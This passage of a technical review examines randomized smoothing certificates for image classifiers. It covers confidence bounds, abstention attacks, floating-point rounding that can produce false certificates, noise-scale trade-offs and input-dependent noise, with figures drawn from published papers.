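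With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 25% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0, because the ceiling is 0.95. Their summary table also contains a misprint. It lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 for σ = 0.5, which is impossible because the ceiling there is 1.91. The detailed results show that the 19% belongs to σ = 1.0, where clean accuracy is 44%, not the 57% in the summary.

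### Forcing an abstention inside the certified radius

The certificate guarantees that g returns the same class throughout the ball, but not that PREDICT can identify that class. Near the edge of the ball, class A's share of the vote may be barely above one half. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this to make PREDICT abstain often.

If p_A is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.6 can lower the vote for A to 53.3%. If there are two classes, PREDICT then abstains more than 99% of the time with 100 noisy copies, about 90% of the time with 1,000, and hardly ever with 10,000.

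Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the vote stays clear. The half-space bound gives this radius directly. If PREDICT needs a vote share of q to answer reliably, the radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With 100 copies, a share of 0.77 is enough for PREDICT to answer at least 99% of the time, and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.27. With 10,000 copies, a share of 0.53 is enough and the radius is 0.60. A system that certifies with 100,000 copies but predicts with 100 is therefore protected against wrong answers over a much larger distance than against abstentions.

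The error rate also applies to each run separately. An attacker who submits thousands of slightly different inputs may get a wrong answer by luck, even when every input lies inside the certified ball.

### Confidence intervals for feature vectors

For a feature extractor, the program estimates g(x) by ĝ, the average of n noisy feature vectors. Nearest-prototype classification then needs the distance from g(x) to each prototype c. Pautov and colleagues point out that computing the distance from ĝ to c many times with fresh noise gives a confidence interval for the expected distance from ĝ to c, which is not the same as the distance from g(x) to c.

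The two differ because the scatter of ĝ adds to the distance. For feature vectors of length one,

E‖ĝ − c‖² = ‖g(x) − c‖² + (1 − ‖g(x)‖²)/n.

Suppose g(x) equals a prototype of length 0.8, so the true distance is zero. With n = 1,000, the average distance from ĝ to the prototype is about 0.019. Repeating the measurement narrows the interval around 0.019 until it excludes the true distance of zero.

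Pautov and colleagues remove this bias by drawing two independent sets of n noisy copies, with averages ĝ₁ and ĝ₂, and estimating the squared distance by the product

(ĝ₁ − c)·(ĝ₂ − c).

Because the two averages are independent, the expected product is the product of their expectations, which is exactly ‖g(x) − c‖².

They then compute an interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent numbers that each lie in a range of width w. With probability at least 1 − β, the average is within w√(ln(2/β)/(2n)) of its expected value. The product is not an average of independent numbers, because multiplying it out gives one term for every pair of copies from the two sets, and each copy appears in n of these n² terms.

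Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average over all n² pairs with a sample size of n. Using n² would make the interval far too narrow, because pairs that share a copy are not independent. We can sort the pairs into n groups of n so that no copy appears twice within a group. The pairs in each group are then independent, so the inequality applies to each group's average, and its proof carries over to the average of all the groups.

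The formula in the paper splits the product into three random terms, gives each a third of the error rate and sets w, the width of each term's range, to 4. At n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, this gives ±0.26 for each term and ±0.79 for their sum. A width of 2 would be enough, since the dot product of two vectors of length at most one lies between −1 and 1, and would halve the total to ±0.40. Applying the inequality to the whole product at once narrows the interval further to ±0.28, since its values lie in a range of width at most 4.5. If the paper's program applies ±0.26 to the whole product, its interval is slightly too narrow, and the guaranteed error rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

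All these intervals are wide compared with typical distances. In the earlier example with prototypes 30° apart and g(x) = 0.8c₁, the squared distances are 0.04 and 0.25. Intervals of ±0.28 around these values overlap heavily, and separating the intervals would take about 6,700 copies in each set.

A simpler calculation needs far fewer. The certified radius depends on the difference between two squared distances, and the term ‖g(x)‖² cancels from that difference. If u is the vector of length one pointing from c₂ towards c₁, the distance γ from g(x) to the boundary is

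γ = u·g(x) + (‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²)/(2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

The only unknown is u·g(x), the expected value of u·f(x + ε) over the noise. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of it, and each sample lies between −1 and 1, so the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a lower bound √(2 ln(1/α)/n) below the sample average. At n = 1,000 this margin is 0.12. In the 30° example, it lowers γ from 0.207 to about 0.090 and the certified radius from 0.26σ to 0.11σ. About 320 noisy copies are enough to certify a positive radius in that example.

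If there are several rival prototypes, we can divide α among them. In retrieval, with thousands of stored vectors, bounding the error of the whole average is better. With probability at least 1 − α, ĝ is within (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))/√n of g(x), which is 0.15 at n = 1,000. This bound does not depend on the number of features or prototypes.

### Estimates without a confidence bound

Xia and colleagues compute the Feature-Space Smoothing radius from a robustness score averaged over 10,000 noisy copies. They mention a lower confidence bound only for the majority-vote method they use for comparison. Without such a bound, their feature radii are estimates, and nothing limits the probability that a given radius is too large.

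The correction is easy to add because the score is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.881, and the radius for a cosine of 0.5 falls from 0.61σ to 0.51σ. A bound that uses the measured spread of the cosines would usually reduce the radius less, by about 0.02σ if the individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The average radii for features would therefore shrink only slightly.

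The largest radii would change more. After 10,000 copies, no valid lower bound on the score can exceed 0.9993, the limit for a unanimous vote, so Φ⁻¹ of the score can't exceed 3.20. With SigLIP 2 at σ = 0.125, Xia and colleagues report a certified radius of 0.375, or 3σ, for 4.8% of retrieval images. If retrieval used a lower bound from the same 10,000 copies, only 0.20 would be left for the term that depends on the boundary, so every rival caption's boundary would have to be more than 80° from the clean image vector. With so many similar captions in the collection, these certificates would probably disappear. The comparison on ImageNet is also slightly uneven, because the majority vote can't certify a radius above 1.60 at σ = 0.5, while the feature method has no such limit.

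Xia and colleagues use eight copies for a language model's image encoder. If g(x) has length 0.91, the average over eight copies is typically 0.15 away from g(x). At σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.046 could move g(x) at most that far. Using 64 copies raised the average cosine under attack from 0.590 to 0.609 but increased the time per image from 0.89 to 4.04 seconds.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

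A fixed sample of 100,000 is often larger than necessary. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a lower bound on p_A above 0.841, which 40 unanimous votes are enough to establish. If A wins only 60% of the votes, a few hundred copies are enough to show that this radius can't be certified. Adaptive methods save computation by checking the votes as they come in and stopping once the result is clear.

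Pautov and colleagues' procedure starts with 1,000 copies and adds 1,000 at a time until the interval for the nearest prototype lies below all the others, or until it reaches 500,000 copies and abstains. At α = 0.001, it abstained on 1.2% to 3.4% of test images, depending on the dataset and the number of examples per class. The average time per image was 0.04 seconds with a starting sample of 1,000 and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

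But repeated checking makes an error more likely, because each interval can fail with probability α and the procedure may compute up to 500 of them for each prototype. The paper's error analysis accounts for the number of classes but not the number of checks, so its stated error rate is too low. The true rate is hard to calculate because successive checks may share most of their data. Adding up the error rates of 500 checks proves only that the total is at most 50% per prototype, which is a very pessimistic limit.

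One standard remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide α among them. Checking at 1,000 copies, then 2,000, and doubling up to 512,000 takes ten checks, and giving each α/10 makes the intervals only 12% wider. For the radius of 0.5 above, ten planned checks raise the number of unanimous votes required from 40 to 54. The other is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with probability 1 − α, so the program can stop at any time. Both reduce the average number of copies needed, but neither increases the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify, so a radius of 4σ still requires more than 218,000 unanimous votes.

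### When rounding creates a false certificate

Confidence bounds account for unlucky noise samples, but they depend on the program really adding Gaussian noise to the input. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) shows that floating-point rounding can violate this assumption enough to produce a false certificate.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they can store small numbers to more decimal places than large ones. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds noise to 0.824. The result can never be 0.0123, because the noise would have to be −0.8117, which has four significant digits. The closest values the computer can store on either side, −0.811 and −0.812, give 0.013 and 0.012. Adding noise to 0 can produce 0.0123, because the noise then needs only three significant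 digits.

A classifier can use this to recognise where a noisy number came from. Voráček and Hein's base classifier takes a number z, subtracts a fixed number a, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result equals z. In the example, 0.836 passes this test with a = 0.824, but 0.0123 fails because it comes back as 0.012.

They set a to 210/255, or about 0.82, and σ to 0.5, and drew 100,000 noisy copies. Practically every noisy copy of a passed the test. Even with a cautious confidence bound, the standard formula certified class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around a, and the bound used in CERTIFY would give 1.9. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at that point, which is 0.82 from a and so inside the certified radius.

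The half-space proof compares the densities of two overlapping Gaussians, so it assumes that every noisy copy of x could also have been a noisy copy of x + δ. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the proof fails in floating-point arithmetic because adding noise to one of these inputs can produce some values that adding noise to the other cannot. The votes at x may therefore be weak evidence about the votes at x + δ.

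The problem gets worse in high dimensions. With σ = 1, Voráček and Hein found that for most pixel values, some other value within two brightness levels could have produced at most 99% of the first value's noisy copies. If half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values are changed in this way, the changed image could have produced at most about 2 in 10 million of the original's noisy copies.

They used this to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, divided into two classes, although every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. In a related test, they raised 512 randomly chosen colour values by one level each, a change of length 0.09, and the share of votes for the certified class fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Such classifiers need only standard linear and ReLU layers. A company could use one to fake certificates on a known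 test set and use an ordinary network for all other inputs.

Voráček and Hein did not find this failure in ordinary trained networks. For one set of CIFAR-10 networks tested on 500 images, the standard procedure and their corrected version gave certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other at every noise scale and radius. This is reassuring for ordinary networks, but the standard certificate is still not a proof.

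### A sound procedure for images

Rounding the noisy image to coarser values before passing it to f hides most of the fine digits, but small errors can still push a value across a rounding threshold. Voráček and Hein estimate that with single-precision numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, no value can cross a threshold this way in about 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 86% of noisy ImageNet images. If we count the remaining 14% of noisy ImageNet images as votes against class A, the certified radius on ImageNet can't exceed 1.08σ. This remedy also relies on software that generates normal random numbers, which introduces rounding errors of its own.

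Their solution avoids adding floating-point noise altogether. Image values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so they define the base model as f preceded by a step that rounds each noisy value to the nearest whole number within a wide fixed range. Smoothing allows any base model, so the theorem covers this one. The rounded noisy value can take only a few thousand different values, and the program can draw it directly with the correct probabilities:

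1. Compute the probability of each whole number under Gaussian noise once, in high-precision arithmetic.
2. Divide the range of a 64-bit random integer into intervals in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Draw a random integer for each colour value of the image and look up its interval to get the noise.
4. Add the noise to the colour value, which is exact for whole numbers, and limit the sum to the fixed range.

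The only remaining error is at the ends of the intervals, where a 64-bit integer can't represent the probabilities exactly. For 100,000 noisy ImageNet images, the probability that this affects any value is below 4 in a million. The program can detect these cases and count them as votes against the class. In the one-number example, the new procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which is below the true distance of 0.82.

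Generating the noise separately for every image raised the certification time from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet with 10,000 copies. Reusing one set of noise for all test images removed almost all of the extra time. Each certificate still has error rate α, but if the noise is unlucky, many certificates may fail together. Reuse is safe for test images chosen before the noise, but an attacker who knows a deployed system's noise can search for an input on which that sample gives the wrong answer.

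The same procedure works for feature extractors that take images, since rounding the input doesn't change the length of the feature vector. Inputs that are not whole numbers, such as the state of a physical simulation, need a more complicated version. Rounding errors affect networks with a small proven Lipschitz constant less, because these networks don't magnify the tiny error in each layer.

### The quality of the random numbers

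Voráček and Hein's procedure still assumes a supply of fair, independent coin tosses. Most programs instead use a pseudorandom generator, which computes a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The confidence bounds assume these numbers are truly random. If the generator favours some values or repeats patterns, the true error rate may be higher than α, and drawing more copies won't fix the problem.

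Whoever runs the certification also has to choose the random seed without looking at the results. At α = 0.001, someone who tries 1,000 seeds and reports the best outcome has up to a 63% chance of certifying an input that should not be certified. Fixing a public seed after the model is final would prevent this.

Finally, each run of f must be independent of the previous ones. Voráček and Hein describe a model that counts its calls and returns class 0 for the first million and class 1 afterwards. An auditor who stops before the millionth call would certify class 0 with the largest radius the sample allows, even though the model later always returns class 1.

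## What does a larger noise scale cost in clean accuracy?

A larger σ multiplies the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but it usually also lowers p_A, because f returns class A for fewer of the noisy copies. The radius grows only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by a smaller factor than σ rises. If f returns A for 97.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2 and the radius is 0.5. Doubling σ then enlarges the radius only if the share stays above 84.1%, where Φ⁻¹ is 1. If there are two classes and the share falls below half, g no longer returns A. When A is the correct class, g then misclassifies the unperturbed input, which lowers clean accuracy.

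### A flat boundary and a slab

The effect of a larger σ depends on the shape of the region where f returns class A, as two simple base models show. In both, x lies at distance 1 from the nearest boundary. The first has a single flat boundary, like the linear classifier discussed earlier, so its certified radius equals the true distance at every σ. The second returns A only in the slab between two parallel boundaries, with x halfway between them. Its top-class probability is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, because noise can push x out of the slab on either side.

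| σ | p_A, flat boundary | R, flat boundary | p_A, slab | R, slab | Distance at which g changes, slab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 99.997% | 1.00 | 99.994% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 1.00 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 1.00 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 76.2% | 1.00 | 52.5% | 0.09 | 0.48 |

For the slab, the certified radius shrinks long before g itself becomes less stable. At σ = 1, g still returns A up to a distance of 0.93, but the certificate covers only 0.48 because it is computed for the worst case, in which all the noise samples not classified as A lie on one side. At a σ of about 1.48, p_A drops to one half and the radius reaches zero. For larger σ, g returns the surrounding class everywhere, even at the centre of the slab.

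The surrounding class then has an infinite true radius, but the certificate at the centre can be tiny. At σ = 1.5, the surrounding class gets 50.5% of the votes there, which certifies a radius of 0.02. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any positive number, however small, some base model has a smoothed version that predicts the same class for every input but has a certified radius equal to that number.

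With 100,000 noisy copies, the best noise scale for this input is about σ = 0.3. The slab's exact radius approaches 1 as σ shrinks, but that many copies can't certify more than 3.81σ, which is 0.38 at σ = 0.1. A typical run certifies a radius of about 0.76 at σ = 0.2, 0.91 at 0.3 and 0.83 at 0.5. The best scale would be different for a wider or narrower slab.

### Accuracy at the same noise scale, then and now

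In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each σ. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The σ = 0.25 model had the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but it could not certify any images at a radius of 1.0. Only the σ = 1.0 model certified any images at a radius of 2.0, and its clean accuracy was 23 points lower than that of the σ = 0.25 model.

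Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) give more recent figures in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, where they tested a method by Carlini and colleagues at fixed noise scales. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy in a single step and passes it to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The diffusion model and the classifier together form the base model f. The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at four radii, all in per cent.

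| Dataset | σ | Base model | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Diffusion denoiser | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Diffusion denoiser | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
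| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Diffusion denoiser | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Diffusion denoiser | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Noise-trained, 2019 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Diffusion denoiser | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

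On ImageNet, the newer base model improves clean accuracy by 17 points at σ = 0.5 and 12 points at σ = 1.0. But raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 18 points with the denoiser, compared with 13 in 2019.

On CIFAR-10, the gain disappears at σ = 1.0. Clean accuracy is almost the same as in 2019, and certified accuracy is lower at every radius where both figures exist. The newer experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000. This lowers the certified radii slightly, but too little to explain a gap of nearly four points at a radius of 1.5.

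Noise-trained networks without a denoiser have improved less. In the 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues, ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 56.5% on ImageNet and 63.4% on CIFAR-10, close to the 2019 results. Using an ensemble as the base model raised these figures to 61.2% and 68.8%.

### Base models that have never seen noise

Much of the potential loss in clean accuracy comes from using a base model trained only on clean images. At σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues found that without noise training, the smoothed model's clean accuracy was 0.4% on ImageNet and 8.4% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%. Noise training raised accuracy by 56 points on ImageNet and 55 on CIFAR-10.

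Noise training adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and keeps the correct label. To justify this, Cohen and colleagues start from the probability that f classifies a noisy copy correctly. They replace f's yes-or-no answer with the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives the correct class, and aim to maximise the logarithm of the average score over the noise. Ordinary training on noisy images instead maximises the average of the logarithms. That average is never larger than the logarithm of the average score, so raising it raises a lower bound on the quantity they aim to maximise.

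The two aims can differ considerably. If the correct class scores 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another, the logarithm of the average score is −0.69, while the average of the logarithms is −1.20. Training therefore penalises a confident mistake on one copy more than a vote would, since a vote can still be correct when a minority of copies are misclassified.

The training noise should match the noise used for certification. Cohen and colleagues fixed the certification noise at σ = 0.5 and found that training at any other noise scale they tested lowered certified accuracy, and that too little training noise seemed worse than too much.

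Noise training also matters for inputs other than images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) studies language models that detect network attacks. Each model reads a connection's features, such as its port and packet counts, as text and labels the connection. Li added noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly, so the certificate covers only changes to those features.

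At σ = 0.25, models trained on clean data had certified accuracies of 14% to 33% in three of the four combinations of model and dataset that Li tested, and 57% in the fourth. Fine-tuning with two noisy copies of each training example raised certified accuracy to between 68% and 100% on two datasets. On a third dataset, it stayed at or below 24% with two copies, but four copies raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

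Li also tested certifying with noise on every feature after training with noise on only some of them. This mismatch lowered certified accuracy by up to 72 points and made the system abstain on up to 68% of inputs. When the training noise also covered every feature, the remaining disadvantage was 4 to 19 points on one of the datasets.

Developers who don't want to retrain a large model can put a denoiser in front of it or fine-tune a small part of it on noisy inputs. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) compares these options for image classifiers. Its fine-tuning methods leave the original weights fixed and train a few added ones, about a thousandth as many as a diffusion denoiser has. On noisy images, one of these methods was consistently more accurate than the same classifier behind a small convolutional denoiser. On ImageNet, the paper's approach performed about as well as a diffusion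 denoiser. The headline accuracies of over 98% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet are given without a noise scale or radius, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table.

### Information that the noise destroys

Some of the loss would remain even with the best possible base model. Suppose two images from different classes differ by a vector of length 1, and f must identify the original from a single noisy copy. The best achievable accuracy is Φ(1/(2σ)), or 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at 0.5 and 69.1% at 1.0. Neither further training nor a denoiser can improve on this, since the denoiser's only input is the noisy copy and it can only estimate missing detail from what images usually look like.

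Averaging 100,000 noisy copies would reproduce x almost exactly, so the full set still contains the information. But f has to process each copy separately. If the base model pooled n copies instead, its certified radius would be divided by √n, as with the batches discussed earlier, which would cancel the benefit of the stronger noise.

Nobody knows the best possible base model, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy loss on real images comes from information that the noise destroys. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the newer base model is 17 points more accurate than the 2019 one under equally strong noise, so destroyed information did not explain all of the loss in 2019. Denoising may not account for the whole gain, because the newer classifier is also much larger, with 305 million parameters, and the denoiser has another 552 million. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, where accuracy has hardly changed,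 destroyed information may explain more of the loss, but a better base model could still show otherwise.

### Shrinking regions and uneven losses between classes

Smoothing also changes the shape of each class's region. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) describe a finding by Mohapatra and colleagues that bounded or convex regions shrink as σ grows, while the regions around them expand. This happens to the slab and also to a right-angled corner. On the line that divides the corner in half, points within 0.77σ of the tip lose their majority because fewer than half of their noisy copies stay inside the corner. At the tip itself, only a quarter do.

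In high dimensions, smoothing preserves only very large decision regions. If the base model assigns a class to a ball, most noisy copies of the ball's centre stay inside it only if its radius exceeds the typical noise length, which is about 13.9 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25 and 55.4 at σ = 1.0. The second figure equals the greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images. A base model for strong noise therefore has to assign its classes to large regions outside the range of valid pixel values, where almost all the noisy copies lie.

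This can hurt some classes much more than others. Súkeník and colleagues measured the accuracy of noise-trained networks on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Between σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.5, average accuracy fell from 85.1% to 67.4%, while the standard deviation across classes rose from 7.6 to 12.2 points. On MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, average accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.9%, and the standard deviation rose from 0.75 to 0.93 points. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the spread could also grow because noise hides the distinguishing details of some classes sooner than those of others.

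In principle, a different base model can offset the shrinkage by enlarging the vulnerable region. But ordinary noise training may shrink the region further, because it optimizes the base model to classify single noisy copies rather than to get the vote right. Suppose three equally common inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0 and class B at −2 and 2. At σ = 1.5, the most accurate base model for single noisy copies returns A only between −0.73 and 0.73. It is right on 68% of all copies, but A gets only 37% of the votes at 0, so g misclassifies that input.

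If the base model instead returns A between −1.5 and 1.5, it classifies only 65% of the noisy copies correctly, but A gets 68% of the votes at 0 and B gets 64% at each of the other two inputs. The smoothed model is therefore right on all three. Training with noise makes the base model familiar with noisy inputs but does not necessarily fix the shrinkage. This is one reason to train for certified accuracy directly, which Cohen and colleagues suggested as a possible improvement.

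### Why σ cannot simply vary with the input

The best noise scale differs between inputs, so one could choose σ separately for each. An input near a boundary could get weak noise, which preserves f's decisions, and an input far from any boundary could get strong noise, which raises the sampling ceiling.

As with the output clusters, a deployed system has to choose σ from x + δ, but the certificate at x assumes the same σ at both points. Suppose the system chooses σ = 0.5 at a CIFAR-10 image x and σ = 0.25 at x + δ, where δ is tiny. Let f return class A at every point more than 20 from x and class B at every closer point. At σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 27.7, so practically all the votes go to A, and 100,000 noisy copies are enough to certify a radius of 1.9. At σ = 0.25 the length is about 13.9, so practically all the votes at x + δ go to B, even though x + δ is within the certified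 radius. Súkeník and colleagues point out that several earlier methods chose the best σ separately for each test input, and that their reported radii are not valid for this reason.

In high dimension, the votes at one noise scale reveal little about the votes at another, even when the two values of σ differ only slightly. The length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of only about 1.3% of its mean, so reducing σ by 5% moves the typical length by about four standard deviations. The noisy copies at the two scales then lie in almost entirely separate shells. The worst-case base model, which is a half-space when the scales are equal, now returns the rival class inside a large ball if σ decreases and outside one if σ increases.

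Súkeník and colleagues calculate how far σ can fall between x and a neighbouring input before certification becomes impossible. The limit on the relative decrease is approximately

√(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d),

so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The table gives their values as percentages, with ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels.

| p_A | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 196,608) |
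| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 9.2% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 99.993% | 10.8% | 5.5% | 0.7% |

These limits apply even if the neighbouring input is almost identical to x. Certifying a useful distance requires even closer noise scales, because the perturbation uses up part of the same margin.

The paper therefore proposes a method in which σ changes very slowly. In the main experiments, the logarithm of σ changes by at most 0.01 or 0.02 per unit of distance, which means σ changes by at most about 1% or 2%. The noise scale depends on the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images. That average can change by no more than the distance x moves, which limits how fast σ can change. To certify a radius, the method checks the highest and lowest values that σ could reach at that distance. If the vote holds for both, it holds for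 every value in between.

The benefits were small. On CIFAR-10, the method mainly reduced the effect of the sampling ceiling at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, and it was generally worse than constant noise at σ = 0.5. With the 1% limit, clean accuracy changed from 85.1% to 85.2% at σ = 0.12, from 79.2% to 78.0% at 0.25 and from 67.4% to 67.3% at 0.5. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the spread between classes hardly changed. Numerical problems prevented use of the method on ImageNet.

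### Certifying the choice of σ

Dual randomized smoothing avoids the limit by choosing σ from a few values and proving that the choice stays the same within a distance R_σ of x. Inside that ball, the system is identical to an ordinary smoothed model with a fixed σ. The usual theorem certifies that model's prediction within a radius R_c, so the system's prediction can't change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

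Sun and colleagues obtain R_σ by using smoothing a second time:

1. A network called the variance estimator looks at noisy copies of x and votes for one of the allowed noise scales, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. This vote uses its own fixed noise scale, σ_e.
2. The standard certification procedure gives a radius R_σ within which the winning noise scale stays the same.
3. The classifier runs on new noisy copies of x with the chosen σ, and the same procedure gives the radius R_c.
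4. The system returns the class and the smaller of the two radii.

Each certification gets half of the permitted error rate, so the total stays at α. A poor choice of σ doesn't make the certificate false, because the proof only requires the choice to be constant.

According to the paper, σ can vary because the proof uses Lipschitz bounds instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But the certificate depends on σ being locally constant, not on which proof is used, since both give the same radius once σ is fixed. The method doesn't overcome the limits in the table. R_σ falls to zero where the chosen σ switches from 0.5 to 1.0, so inputs near a switch get almost no certificate.

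The estimator also has to work under strong noise. Its noise scale σ_e must be at least as large as the largest σ it can select, or its own sampling ceiling would limit the final radius. With the choices above, it has to process CIFAR-10 images at σ_e = 1.0 or more, where the classifier in the earlier table gets fewer than half of them right.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each training image to estimate its radius at every allowed σ, then convert the radii into target probabilities with a softmax. The middle σ gets a target of 71% if the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, but only 36% if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, because a wrong choice would then matter little. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds at a fixed σ.

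With the classifier fine-tuned for the chosen noise scales, dual smoothing on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 70.5% and certified accuracies of 45.3% at a radius of 0.5, 17.8% at 1.25 and 6.7% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 without fine-tuning had a higher clean accuracy, 73.5%, and higher certified accuracies at 0.5 (49.5%) and 1.25 (19.5%), but its certified accuracy at 2.0 was zero. A fixed σ of 1.0 had a certified accuracy of 4.9% at 2.0, also lower than dual smoothing's.

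The ImageNet results are less favourable. Dual smoothing reached 74.0% clean accuracy and certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% at radii of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the first three radii over Jeong and Shin's earlier varying-noise method, which amount to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.5 was more accurate than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 was seven percentage points more accurate at 2.0. Anyone who knows in advance which radius matters would therefore do better on ImageNet with a fixed σ. Dual smoothing is more useful when a single system has to certify both small and large radii.

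## Does the guarantee weaken as the input dimension grows?

For a given noise scale σ and top-class probability p_A, the certified ℓ2 radius does not depend on the input dimension d, because the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) does not contain it. The 0.80/σ bound for feature vectors does not depend on d either. But a radius of the same length covers less of a larger image, and the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as d grows. Some papers state that the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d, which is true only if σ falls at that rate.

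### The same radius in a larger image

At σ = 0.5, the noise vector for a 224 by 224 colour image is seven times as long as for a CIFAR-10 image (194 compared with 27.7), but the proof holds for both. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 1.9 in either case.

However, an attacker who spreads a perturbation of length 1.9 evenly over the whole image can change every colour value by 8.8 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.25 levels on the larger image. Ordinary changes to an image also get longer as the dimension grows. Adding 0.1 to every value is a perturbation of length 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on the larger image.

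Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that certifying a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive at a higher resolution. But they argue that larger images can also tolerate stronger noise, so σ can grow with the resolution. They illustrate this with a photograph of a hummingbird with noise of σ = 0.5, where the bird is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56.

### What averaging pixels does to the noise

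They make this argument precise with a classifier that first shrinks the image. Suppose f′ is a base model for 56 by 56 images, and a smoothed model uses it with σ = 0.25. A new base model f for 224 by 224 images divides each image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, replaces each block with its average, and passes the result to f′.

If we add noise to the large image, each average contains the noise from 16 pixels. Averaging 16 independent values divides the standard deviation by √16 = 4. We can therefore use σ = 1.0 on the large image, and f′ will receive the same noise as before, with σ = 0.25. The votes have the same distribution, so p_A doesn't change. If p_A is 97.7%, the certified radius is 0.5 on the small image and 2.0 on the large one.

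Calculating the length of an attack gives the same factor. To raise one pixel of the small image by t, an attacker has to raise the average of a 16-pixel block in the large image by t. The shortest perturbation that does so raises every pixel in the block by t and has length 4t. Every attack on the small image therefore has to be four times as long on the large one.

Multiplying an image's width and height by k multiplies d by k², and both σ and the ℓ2 radius can grow by a factor of k, in proportion to √d. If each pixel becomes a block of identical pixels, the image's ℓ2 norm also grows by a factor of k, so the radius stays the same relative to that norm. The ℓ∞ radius doesn't change, because a perturbation of t in every pixel is still t after averaging each block.

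The construction shows that higher resolution need not make certification harder, but not that the extra detail helps, because f discards that detail and is exactly as accurate as the classifier for small images.

### When extra coordinates do not help

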